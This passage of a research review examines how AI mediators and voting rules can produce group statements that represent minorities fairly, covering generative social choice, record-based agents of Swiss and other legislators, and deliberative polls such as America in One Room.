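|---|---|---|---|
| Veto method closely related to the one above | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0014 |
| Borda count, which awards points for each rank | 0.0075 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze method, as in the Habermas Machine | 0.0108 | 0.0030 | 0.0033 |
| Most first choices | 0.0865 | 0.0158 | 0.0128 |
| New statement that a GPT model wrote from the 20 | 0.0055 | 0.0090 | 0.0238 |
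| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 | 0.0072 |

The veto method did best, and choosing the statement with the most first choices did worse than choosing at random. On abortion, the Schulze method's critical ε was more than ten times that of the veto method, but still only about 0.01. These averages alone give the Habermas Machine's designers little reason to change their voting method.

The better argument for a veto is that it protects minorities in unusual cases. Chooi and colleagues imagine a mediator that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. Because the Schulze method limits the effect of near-copies, it treats the neutral statements much like a single candidate if voters regard them as interchangeable. A slight majority can then make the insulting statement win. Under the veto rule, any minority larger than 1% could block it.

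LLM-written statements also did badly when all the voters were conservative personas. On abortion, the statement that the GPT model wrote from 20 drafts had an average critical ε of 0.23, compared with 0.18 for a random draft and 0.001 for the veto method. Describing the voters to the model reduced the average to 0.11. Statements that a model writes to express common ground may therefore suit the general public better than a council where most members lean one way. The voters were simulated, so this needs testing with people, although the voting rules ranked in the same order on real preference data.

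A voting rule can choose only among the drafts the mediator has written. The Habermas Machine's designers say in their Knight First Amendment Institute paper that they prevented exact duplicates among its candidate statements but did nothing else to make them diverse or representative. They think the candidates should ideally reflect majority and minority views in proportion.

### Several statements instead of one

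A group that doesn't need to agree on a single text can publish a slate of several statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this that gives minorities a claim to a statement of their own. With n people and k statements, the method matches each statement to about n ÷ k people. The slate must also satisfy a condition called balanced justified representation. The slate fails if at least n ÷ k people would all give some other statement a certain rating or higher, while all of them rate the statement they were matched to below that level.

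For a slate of five statements from the committee of ten, n ÷ k is two, so a group needs at least two members to be entitled to a statement. The two members worried about cost meet that threshold. The one member worried about cameras does not, so the method could match her with a supporter of the charge and give them both a statement in favour of it. She would be guaranteed a statement of her own only on a slate of ten.

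To build a slate, the method finds n ÷ k people and a statement that makes the least satisfied of them as satisfied as possible. It adds the statement, sets those people aside, and repeats with the remaining people. Fish and colleagues proved that this always meets the condition, provided an LLM can write the best possible statement for a group and predict ratings perfectly. The model must also consider enough people at once. For 100 people and five statements, they showed that no process can guarantee representation if the model can consider only 16 people at a time. They also showed that random samples can be enough when people's opinions have some structure, as real opinions probably do.

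In August 2024, the team used GPT-4o to turn the views of 100 Americans on abortion into five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but accepted it in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the team matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four of them said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

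This is an impressive result, but a slate that GPT-4o wrote in one step reached 78 by the same test. The matching also helped both slates by pairing people with statements they liked. Comparing the people left out is more useful. The largest group with a shared complaint against the team's slate had five members, who all preferred a statement calling for abortion to be a crime in every case. The largest such group for the one-step slate had nine. Neither group was close to the 20 members needed to break the condition, so a slate can count as representative even if it has no statement for a minority of 5%.

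A slate of statements that covers every view can still give a minority too much space. In a follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia consider a slate with one statement for a proposal and one against it. The two statements take up equal space, so the slate is misleading if far more people hold one view than the other. Their condition makes each opinion's share of the space match its share of the people.

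### Equal accuracy

All these rules can go wrong if a model predicts the ratings and is more accurate for some members than for others. Suppose a reward model predicts nine members' ratings exactly but predicts that the member worried about cameras will give A 4.2 instead of 2.2. The average error across the ten members is only 0.2, but A now appears to cover two factions, as many as B.

The Knight First Amendment Institute paper compares such a model to a ballot that some voters find confusing. It warns that errors may be larger for people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English. The designers suggest that the system could ask a member a clarifying question when a prediction is uncertain, or show members its predictions so they can correct them. In a committee of ten, asking everyone to rate the final drafts would be simplest.

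Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) could predict their participants' ratings. Its average error was 0.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging a person's ratings of the other seven answers. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity. It did differ by political party, but the effect was tiny. These checks did not compare accuracy between large and small opinion groups, which matters more for protecting minorities.

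The errors also varied by model. On 15 political questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's adjusted score was 0.23 based on people's ratings and 0.33 based on the predictions, which would have moved it from seventh place to second. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) already uses a judge model's predicted ratings instead of people's to score its models on the same 60 questions. Predictions may be good enough for early comparisons, but a developer who trained a mediator on them could reward it for the judge's mistakes.

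### An argument nobody answers

None of the five formulas measures whether anyone has answered the member who asked how long the council would keep the camera images. Acting alone, she can block a draft only if she prefers more than 90% of the possible drafts to it. Coverage counts her as a third of the committee if the software puts her in her own faction, but otherwise it may not count her view at all.

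Counting arguments instead of people would help. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits people's responses into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's text covers. Her point about the images would then count once, the same as a point that all seven supporters made. This check shows only that the text mentions the argument. To check for a reply, an evaluator could use an argument graph and look for unanswered attacks.

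A model might also raise the question again. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), an LLM joins a group chat about which employee to promote. Its instructions are to agree with the others at first, then gently question the prevailing opinion. A similar agent could ask about the images so the member doesn't have to keep repeating herself. But the instructions also let the agent present a point as its own opinion, so the committee might not realise that one of its members holds that view.

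The same project shows how a definition can distort a summary. It instructs another LLM to treat any position shared by at least two of the four participants as the consensus. If the group split two against two, both positions would count as the consensus.

### A minority claim that is false

Suppose one of the members worried about cost says that ambulances would have to pay, although every draft exempts them. A statement could get a higher coverage score for repeating her mistake. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can seem more pluralistic just by producing more views, including unsupported ones, and argues that evaluators should check validity as well as coverage.

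OvertonBench's definition of a reasonable view, borrowed from earlier work, doesn't fully solve this because a popular falsehood could qualify. The definition accepts a view if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Rules that use ratings have trouble too. If the member gave the lowest rating to every draft that left out her claim, the worst-off rule might choose a draft that included it.

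A mediator can separate the mistaken claim from the concern behind it. It could write, "Ambulances are exempt. Two members want similar protection for hospital staff who work at night." It should check the supporters' facts just as carefully. If they say that the charge would halve asthma admissions, the statement shouldn't repeat this merely because seven people believe it.

### Groups without seats, and seats that don't match votes

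All five formulas count only the people taking part, so a statement could get a perfect score even if it made life much harder for people nobody represents. Suppose nobody on the committee speaks for disabled drivers who can't use the buses. Their share of the members is zero, so they are due no influence. They also have no faction to cover and no vote to block anything with, and no prediction about them can be wrong.

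The committee has to invite or consult the people affected before a mediator starts work. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper suggests that digital tools could let many more of them take part. An evaluator could also survey residents, group them by opinion as OvertonBench does, and ask each group to rate the committee's statement, though the result would still depend on whom the survey reached.

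Elections create a related problem because a party's share of the seats may differ from its share of the votes. Suppose the committee's factions are parties. The supporters' party won 48% of the vote, the party worried about cost won 32%, and the party worried about cameras won 20%. Weighting the ratings by votes instead of seats changes the averages:

| Draft | Average by seats | Average by votes |
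|---|---|---|
| A | 3.94 | 3.45 |
| B | 3.79 | 3.69 |
| C | 3.53 | 3.55 |

B now wins instead of A. The result under the veto rule also changes. When the three drafts are equally likely, the core contains only A if faction size is measured by seats, and only B if it is measured by votes. Coverage and the worst-off rule give the same results as before because they don't depend on faction size.

Seats are the natural basis for a statement meant to help the committee reach a decision it can pass. Votes are better if the statement is meant to express what the city thinks, although they leave out people who didn't or couldn't vote. A developer who trains or tests a model on parliamentary records uses seats by default, and should say so.

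### Absorbing dissent or showing it

A statement can also score well on every measure because it hides a disagreement. The texts below show three ways to treat the objection to the cameras.

| Treatment | Example |
|---|---|
| Absorb it | "We accept a charge with a discount for night workers, and the council should delete camera images within a day." |
| Mark it in the statement | "We accept a charge with a discount for night workers. One member's support depends on the council deleting camera images within a day." |
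| Add a minority report | "One member opposes the charge because the cameras would record every driver. She would prefer paper permits." |

All ten members might give the first text a high rating, but a reader can't tell from it that one member agreed only in exchange for the rule on images. If the council later decides that daily deletion is too expensive, it may drop the rule without realising it has broken an agreement. Measuring proportional influence doesn't reveal the problem either, since her objection clearly shaped the text.

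*Living constitutions* (2026) argues for showing dissent in a constitution that sets out how an AI model should behave. If people still disagree about a provision after informed discussion, the constitution records a main version and one or more minority versions with the same standing. A minority version can replace the main one in a later revision. Keeping the minority versions also lets people notice if the same group loses every time, which would suggest a fault in the process.

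The requirement for informed discussion would keep the ambulance mistake out of a minority report, but it could also give a majority an excuse to dismiss any dissent as ignorance. *Living constitutions* says that the body that drafts the main text should also draft the minority versions. In the committee, this would let the seven supporters outvote the objectors on the wording of their own objection, so the wording should at least require the objectors' approval.

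Equal standing is harder to justify for a committee's statement. Printing one member's view beside that of nine others, with no numbers, would mislead readers in the way that Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia describe. A minority report should therefore include the number of people who support it. Such a report also exposes the dissenter, because everyone in a group of ten will know who she is. And if members can always publish their own version, they may try less hard to agree.

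The best treatment depends on what she still thinks after the discussion. If the rule on images fully answers her objection, the statement can incorporate it. If her support is conditional, the statement should mention the condition. If she remains opposed, she should have a minority report.

Developers could test for hidden dissent by adapting the method that Cunningham, Cross and Greene used for summaries. They would give readers only the statement and ask who had objected, to what, and whether the objection still stood. If readers could not identify the objection to the cameras, the statement would have hidden it, even if the members had rated the text highly. The member who objected should then decide whether to change the wording, since she may prefer to concede quietly rather than have it publicly recorded that she stood alone.

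## Agents built from legislators' records

A party with dozens of members in parliament can't easily ask each of them to rate every draft of a statement. Several research teams have therefore built agents, LLMs that act in a person's place. Each agent reads the public record of what one legislator has said and done, then rates the drafts as that legislator might. The agents use a general-purpose LLM, which avoids having to train a reward model on votes. The approach is useful only if the ratings resemble the legislator's own, and so far there is little direct evidence that they do.

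### Records, personas and instructions

Researchers use the term "digital twin" loosely, and agents called this can have very different information about the person they represent. The invented examples below show how three digital twins of the committee member worried about cameras might respond to a new draft on the car charge.

| Agent | What it knows | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Record-based agent | Her speeches and votes | "I voted against number-plate cameras in 2021, so I oppose this clause." |
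| Persona | Her party, age and district | "My party defends civil liberties, so I have doubts about the cameras." |
| Instructed agent | What she told it in an interview | "I could accept the cameras if the council deleted the images within a day." |

A record-based agent could give the last response only if she had already stated her condition in public.

*PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulates legislators who have no individual record. Its agents debate 100 fictional bills. For a legislator elected by a district, the simulation weights a bill's effect on local industries at 70% and the party's position at 30%. Legislators elected from a party list consider only the party. This design suits researchers who want to switch one influence on or off and see what changes, but it can't show what any real politician would accept.

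*Habermolt*, a public web platform, is built on instructed agents. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and joins discussions on their behalf, often when the user isn't present. The user can edit the notes and rewrite or withdraw an opinion. Legislators represented by agents built from their records usually have no such control and may not know the agents exist.

### How the Swiss agents work

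The most detailed experiment with record-based agents is in a doctoral thesis by Gudiño-Rosero (2026), *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, in a chapter based on work with J. C. Yang and D. Helbing. It covers 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties. Each party's agents try to agree on a statement about a proposal that is going to a popular vote:

1. Software gathers votes, speeches, party documents and the texts of bills from December 2003 to December 2023. It translates the German, French and Italian texts into English.
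2. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, picks out the policies in each document, the lawmaker's position on them, and the people they affect, such as early retirees or cross-border commuters. It links these to the document and to any vote. The result is a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, with a separate graph for each lawmaker and policy topic.
3. The software merges duplicate entries. For example, "Pension Age Increase" and "Statutory Retirement Age Reform" can become one entry, provided the lawmaker took the same position on both and they affect the same people.
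4. When a new proposal arrives, each agent searches its lawmaker's graphs and writes a position with reasons. It does not guess how the lawmaker voted on the proposal. It receives the recorded vote and has to write a position that fits it.
5. A newer model, GPT-5.6-luna, acts as mediator. It reads the positions of all the party's agents and writes four candidate statements of at most 200 tokens each.
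6. Every agent comments on what each candidate gets right, omits and distorts, and sums up its agreement in one sentence. Software converts this sentence into a rating from 1 to 5.
7. The candidate with the highest average rating wins the round. The mediator uses the comments on it to write four new candidates, and the process runs for five rounds.

The mediator's role comes from the Habermas Machine, but the agents replace the people who wrote opinions and critiques there.

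LLMs tend to choose the middle of a scale when asked for a number, which is why the software works out the rating from a sentence. It compares the sentence's embedding with those of five reference sentences, which run from strong disagreement (1) to strong agreement (5). If s₁ to s₅ are the similarities and m is the smallest of them, the rating is

Σ k × (sₖ − m) ÷ Σ (sₖ − m)

where k runs from 1 to 5. Suppose the similarity rises in equal steps from the first reference sentence to the last. The five weights are then 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the rating is 4.0, even though the agent's sentence is closest to strong agreement.

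Gudiño-Rosero scores each statement by its coverage, with a threshold of 3.75. The factions are groups of lawmakers within a party who voted alike before the final votes on bills. The same agents also rate the party's official press release on the proposal. The coverage gap is the generated statements' coverage minus that of the press release, so a positive gap means the statements satisfied more factions.

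### Results by party

The test used 12 proposals put to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026, but not every party had issued a press release on each one. A proposal counts as an improvement in the table only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the coverage gap was above zero after five rounds. The last two columns come from checks that used the lawmakers' own speeches on the proposals.

| Party | Improvements, main test | Improvements, press releases rated from speeches | Correlation between agent and speech-based ratings |
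|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| The Liberals (FDP) | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | Not reported |

Across the six parties, the generated statements did better than the press releases in 47 of 62 comparisons, even though only the generated statements were limited to 200 tokens. The confidence intervals come from repeating the generation and rating steps, so they measure how much the models' output varies between runs, not how closely the ratings match the lawmakers' views.

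The mediator seems to have helped. Gudiño-Rosero also tested three parties with a version in which each agent proposed a statement and the agents chose among them, and coverage was lower for all three. A version in which each faction first wrote its own statement did better for the Greens and the Centre but worse for the other parties tested.

The speech check is a weaker test of the main result than it appears. GPT-4o-mini rated the press releases again, this time using transcripts of each lawmaker's speeches on the proposal instead of the knowledge graph. It did not rate the generated statements again, so the check compares ratings produced by two different methods. If one method tends to give higher ratings, that difference alone could create or remove a coverage gap. The Liberals' result changed the most, falling from 9 of 10 to 3 of 7, although the smaller set of proposals may explain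 some of the fall.

The correlations show how closely the two methods agreed about the same press releases. A correlation of 0.68 means that one set of ratings accounts for about 46% of the variation in the other, compared with about 5% for a correlation of 0.22. For the Swiss People's Party, ratings from an agent built from 20 years of records only weakly predicted how the same model would rate a press release after reading the lawmaker's recent speeches.

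### Why the results were weaker on the right

Gudiño-Rosero suspects that the agents capture left-wing arguments more accurately than socially conservative ones, and offers two possible reasons. Earlier research found that conservatives' attitudes cover a wider range, so their records may give an agent more mixed evidence. Politicians on the right may also spend more time describing or judging how things are, while those on the left more often state what they want done, which is easier to label as support or opposition. The thesis adds that the models' original training data may represent some parties better than others.

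These explanations are plausible, but the results do not fully fit them. The Centre had almost the lowest correlation with the speech-based ratings, yet its statements improved on 9 of 10 press releases. The Evangelical People's Party, which had the weakest results, is socially conservative but not a typical right-wing party on economic or environmental questions. The counts are also so small that two more improvements would have given the Swiss People's Party 9 of 11, about the same rate as the Social Democrats.

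A party can also show little improvement because its press releases were already good. If a release covers three of a party's four factions, a new statement can add at most one more. A correlation can be low because a party's members all gave similar ratings, which leaves little variation to predict. Publishing each party's coverage scores and the spread of its ratings would help distinguish these cases from real errors by the agents.

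Another Swiss experiment found the opposite pattern on a different task. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues, 2026) tested how well LLMs could place 225 members of the National Council on a scale from 0 (right) to 10 (left), compared with scores calculated from 1,000 recorded votes. The errors varied most for the Social Democrats, whom the models tended to place too far to the right. GPT-5 placed one Social Democrat with a score of 9.0 at 6.5 on its own, and at 7.1 when it also had a summary of the member's committees and affiliations. This task differs from judging whether a text represents a politician, but the result counts against any general rule that LLMs understand the left better.

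### Who graded the statements

No lawmaker read the generated statements, which is a more serious problem than the differences between parties. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positions, commented on the drafts and gave the verdicts that became ratings. The mediator wrote its statements from those positions and revised them using the comments, but the parties' press officers had neither the positions nor the comments. A statement could therefore score well by repeating the agents' phrases, even if the lawmakers would not have recognised their own views in it.

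*Habermolt* shows the risk of relying on one model as a judge. Its developers compared several ways of writing a group statement, using the opinions in ten of the platform's discussions. Two LLMs judged which statement represented each participant better. One method asked an LLM for a single statement with the instruction to "be specific". GPT-5.4-mini preferred the result to an ordinary statement in 26% of the comparisons where its verdict was consistent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 87%. If the developers had used only one of these judges, they would have drawn a confident conclusion about the method that the other judge's results contradict.

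Gudiño-Rosero could reduce the circularity by having some agents rate the final statements without contributing to them. A much better test would be to send lawmakers the press release and the generated statement, unlabelled and in random order, and ask how well each represents them. Even a few dozen replies would be more informative than further runs of the same model.

Press releases are also an awkward standard because parties write them to persuade voters and show unity. Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges this and says that higher coverage does not make a statement a more authentic party position. In its press release on a proposed climate fund, for example, the Centre warned that the fund could cost up to 9.5 billion Swiss francs a year and noted that the government already spent about 2 billion on climate protection and the energy transition. The generated statement gave no figures but added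 worries about pressure on the cantons and too much centralisation, so it may have reflected more of the lawmakers' concerns.

Both texts opposed the fund without indicating whether anyone in the party disagreed. Gudiño-Rosero suggests instructing future versions to report points of disagreement and then testing whether coverage stays as high.

Party discipline distorts the agents too. If a lawmaker voted for a bill only on party orders, their agent will still defend it, and the lawmaker may be grouped with the bill's sincere supporters. Using earlier votes should help, since members may have more freedom before the final vote. Party discipline is weaker in Switzerland than in Britain, so the same method might find hardly any factions to cover in the House of Commons, where most members vote with their party most of the time.

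### Predicting how legislators vote

The Swiss agents received the votes on each proposal in advance, but other researchers have had models predict votes. This is a more objective test because each prediction is either right or wrong. Many of the resulting scores are less impressive than they look, however, because a legislator's vote can often be predicted from party alone.

In *Political Actor Agent*, Li, Gong and Jiang (2024) built agents for 432 members of the US House of Representatives. Each agent had a profile of its member and a sample of 20 past votes. For each bill, it considered what was best for the country, what constituents wanted and what party leaders wanted. Agents for party leaders and other influential members voted first, and the remaining agents saw those predicted votes before choosing. With GPT-4o-mini, the agents predicted 91.8% of votes correctly. The table shows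 the results when the team removed or disguised some of the information.

| Change to the profile | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.8% |
| No past votes | 83.4% |
| No record of sponsored bills | 83.6% |
| No personal details, including party | 82.9% |
| No information about the constituency | 90.9% |
| Names and bill numbers replaced with random numbers | 90.8% |

Past votes clearly helped. Hiding the names made little difference, so the agents were probably not just recalling what particular members had done. When all the agents voted at once, without seeing the leaders' choices, accuracy fell to 80.7%, so much of their success may have come from following the party. Li and colleagues did not report how accurate it would have been to assume that everyone voted with their party, so it is hard to tell how much the individual records added.

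Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, gave Llama 3 8B old tweets by each member of Congress and had it write new ones in answer to 20 questions about a bill. A classifier then predicted each member's vote from the votes of colleagues with similar generated tweets. Its median accuracy across 13 bills was 87%, but on some bills it was less accurate than assuming that members voted with their party. The classifier also required other members' votes on the same bill, so it could not have forecast the result.

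Party information also predicted members' scores well in the Swiss study of ideology. Giving every member their party's average score produced an average error of 0.30 points, while the best LLM method in the main comparison had an error of 0.58, even with information about the member's committees and affiliations. The party average had an unfair advantage because Yuan and colleagues calculated it from the same scores that the models had to predict. Still, an agent meant to capture differences within a party has to predict members' scores more accurately than the party average does.

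Results also depend heavily on the model and the set of votes. The Political Actor Agent method had an F1 score of 0.92 on its original data with GPT-4o-mini. In *Enhancing LLMs in Predictive Political QA with Semi-Structured Data* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the method was tested with Llama 3.1 8B on a different set of American votes and scored only 0.44 on an F1 measure that gave yes and no votes equal weight. Liu and colleagues raised the score to 0.56 by having a model infer a legislator's attitude from the most relevant past votes and by adding data on which legislators tended to vote alike. A coin toss would score about 0.50 if yes and no votes were equally common.

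### The European Parliament and the US Senate

The European Parliament is a harder test than the US Congress because its members belong both to a national party and to a European political group, which sometimes disagree. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, used a model to predict 27,770 individual votes on 47 proposals from 2024. Their personas included each member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, party and group, but no voting record. The model learned about each proposal from speeches by the groups' representatives, with names and parties removed.

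Llama 3.1 70B achieved an F1 score of 0.793, weighted by how common each kind of vote was. Always predicting a vote in favour would have scored 0.666, since members supported the proposals 77% of the time. The model almost never predicted an abstention, although abstentions made up about 6% of the votes. It did best with centre-left, liberal and green members and worst with groups at the edges, on both the far left and the right. This differs from the simple left-right gap suggested by the Swiss thesis. Without a persona, the model voted for all but four of the 47 proposals, so it may have done best with members whose votes resembled its default.

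Kreutner and colleagues also replaced the speeches with versions that argued the opposite case. Personas from the centre-left, liberal and green groups mostly kept their votes, while those from groups at the political edges switched to voting against proposals much more often. A speech is unlikely to sway real politicians from these groups so easily. A mediator working with such agents could report that it had persuaded dissenters when it had only exposed a weakness in the model. Tying the Swiss agents to recorded votes prevents them from switching sides, but not from accepting a draft too readily.

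Agents can also seem realistic without predicting how legislators would act. In *Simulating The U.S. Senate*, Baker and Azher (2024) simulated six members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, using short GPT-3.5-written descriptions of their policies and character. The agents debated aid to Ukraine and agreed on an emergency package after hearing that Russia was about to overrun the country. A high-school government teacher and a former congressional staffer rated these debates 8.1 and 6.8 out of 10 for believability. Baker and Azher did not compare the agents' choices with the senators' actual votes, so the agreement is not evidence that the real senators would have compromised.

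### Letting people correct their agents

An agent that has misunderstood someone could in principle ask them, but early results from *Habermolt* suggest that this helps only if people take part. The opinions agents wrote in a discussion were more alike when they worked from stored notes alone (average similarity 0.745) than when they had first interviewed their users about the topic (0.649), although only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words, which suggests that the model's tendencies were masking differences between users. Having more notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

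Users could correct these opinions at any time, and the platform sends a weekly email highlighting an action that may have misrepresented the user. Yet only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through the platform's own agents ever revised one. Changing an agent's notes affects what it writes later but not the opinions it has already submitted, so a busy legislator with an agent active in dozens of discussions would have to find and fix each inaccurate opinion individually.

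Legislators may also object to having an agent at all, because a good model of a politician could help others pressure them. Helm and colleagues suggest that predictions of who might break with their party could help "stakeholders" decide where to spend resources, and that spending could include lobbying. Gudiño-Rosero cites the risk of manipulation as a reason to represent parties instead of individual politicians. But the system still has to build an agent for each lawmaker before it can represent the party, so anyone running it would have the individual agents too.

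## Deliberative polls as a test of AI influence and of simulated citizens

A model that can predict how a legislator will vote may still fail to predict how a discussion would change her mind. Legislative records rarely show such changes, but deliberative polls measure them by asking participants to rate the same proposals before and after a balanced discussion. If the committee of ten held such a poll, it might show that a member worried about cost raised her rating of the car charge from 2 out of 10 on Friday to 5 on Sunday, while a transcript might show only that she asked a question about asthma.

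Researchers have used such ratings to ask whether talking to an LLM changes people's views the way deliberation does. They have also asked whether personas change their answers the way real people do. Both kinds of study draw on an event called America in One Room.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them and a control group of 844 people. The participants stayed in the same groups of about 13 all weekend, alternating between 90-minute discussions and sessions in which they questioned experts. Before and after the weekend, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

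Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other. Most members of each party who took a position also leaned towards their party's end. After the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer together on 22 of the 26. On 19, they were significantly closer or ended up on the same side of the scale. The control group hardly changed.

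The table shows the average ratings for five of the polarised proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 | 4.7 → 2.9 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
| Fund a savings bond for every child | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
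| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
| Commit to a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

When the gap between the parties narrowed, they usually did not meet in the middle. On undocumented immigrants, Republicans moved a long way towards the Democrats, who moved slightly further away. On the savings bond, both parties turned against the idea, but Democrats' support started higher and fell more.

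People who started at 0 or 10 moved towards the other side on all 26 proposals. Some of this would have happened anyway, because they could move in only one direction, but they moved significantly more than similar people in the control group. Participants also rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. These are large increases for one weekend, although both averages were still on the cold half of the scale. According to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room*, participants' average score on seven factual questions rose from 46% to 60%, while the control group's rose by one point.

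### Whether the results are a fair standard

Anyone who uses these shifts to judge other kinds of influence assumes that deliberation changed people's views for good reasons. A one-sided briefing could undermine that assumption by pushing participants in whatever direction its author wanted. Hewitt and colleagues, who use the polls as a standard, accept that nobody can select the briefing material from a completely neutral position.

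To keep the deliberation balanced, Fishkin and colleagues had experts from different sides and an advisory committee vet the arguments for and against each proposal. Moderators asked for further arguments, and groups could send questions to neutral fact-checkers. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Participants moved left on four of the five issues and right on the economy, so the results did not consistently favour one party.

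These safeguards protect well against partisan bias but less well against omissions, because a committee drawn from both parties may overlook an argument that neither party makes. The sample also had a gap that briefings could not fill, because only registered voters took part. No undocumented immigrant could say what a forced return would mean, although many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances.

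Another doubt is that people who agree to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers may be unusually open to persuasion. The American Interest's *What I Learned from Listening to Americans Deliberate* (2019), an organiser's account, describes invitees who suspected a timeshare sales pitch. NORC contacted some people four or five times before they agreed to come. The organisers say this persistence made the sample representative, because it brought in reluctant people as well as enthusiasts.

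*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) also compared participants with the control group before the event. The two groups did about equally well on five of seven general political knowledge questions and held almost identical views of people who strongly disagreed with them. These similarities make a serious imbalance less likely, but neither comparison directly measures willingness to change one's mind.

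Most of the policy shifts did not last. The 2024 study combined the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Ten months after the event, participants had moved much of the way back towards their original scores, and the remaining change seemed to disappear when compared with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll is meant to show what the public thinks while the arguments are fresh. They expect participants to drift back after returning to their usual friends and news sources, and argue that this does not make the advice participants gave at the time less useful.

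This is a good answer for a council that wants advice on a decision due next month, but it is less satisfying if the shifts are supposed to define good influence. Participants may have forgotten the arguments, or they may have decided at home that the mood of the weekend had swayed them. The scores don't show which of these happened.

Voting intentions showed a more lasting difference. A year after the event, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. The team estimate that the policy shifts over the weekend raised the chance of voting for Biden by only about two percentage points, which explains little of the gap. They also argue that deliberation made people more politically engaged, for example by leading them to follow the campaign more closely.

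### Less disagreement is not always the goal

Two groups can end up with the same spread of opinions in very different ways, as Goyal and colleagues point out, so reduced disagreement is not a good test of every discussion. In this invented example, four people rate the car charge from 0 to 10.

| Person | Before | After, everyone moderates | After, people change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 6 |
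| Second | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Third | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Fourth | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Both discussions leave the group with ratings of 3, 4, 6 and 7. In the first, though, the two people with the strongest views simply softened them. In the second, the strongest opponent became a supporter and the strongest supporter became an opponent. Goyal and colleagues measure this difference with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Ignoring ties, it is

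τ = (pairs who stay in the same order − pairs who swap order) ÷ all pairs

Four people form six pairs. All six keep their order in the first discussion, so τ is 1. In the second, three pairs keep their order and three swap, so τ is 0. A low τ means people have moved relative to one another, even if the overall spread is unchanged.

In the control groups for Meta's two events, opinions consistently converged without any discussion, so falling disagreement can be a by-product of answering the same survey twice. Participants' opinions converged on some questions and diverged on others. τ was lower for participants than for the control group on 97% of questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, so deliberation did reshuffle opinions. But confusion would also reshuffle them, so a low τ is a sign that opinions moved, not proof that good arguments moved them.

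### DeliberationBench

DeliberationBench tests whether people's views shift after a conversation with an LLM the way participants' views shifted in four American deliberative polls. The polls took place between 2019 and 2023, starting with America in One Room. Of the benchmark's 65 proposals, 29 concern American politics and 36 concern how AI chatbots should behave. (*When Do More Voices Hurt?*, an unrelated study from the same year, has a benchmark with the same name that tests ways for several LLMs to answer questions together.)

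Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals on their topic, talked to the model and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed their topic. The rest talked about travel and served as a control group, because using a chatbot might itself change someone's views on how chatbots should behave.

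The researchers invited people to treat the model as a discussion partner, and they did not tell the models to persuade anyone. The conversations on policy lasted about ten minutes on average, and around 44% of participants in them said the conversation had changed their views.

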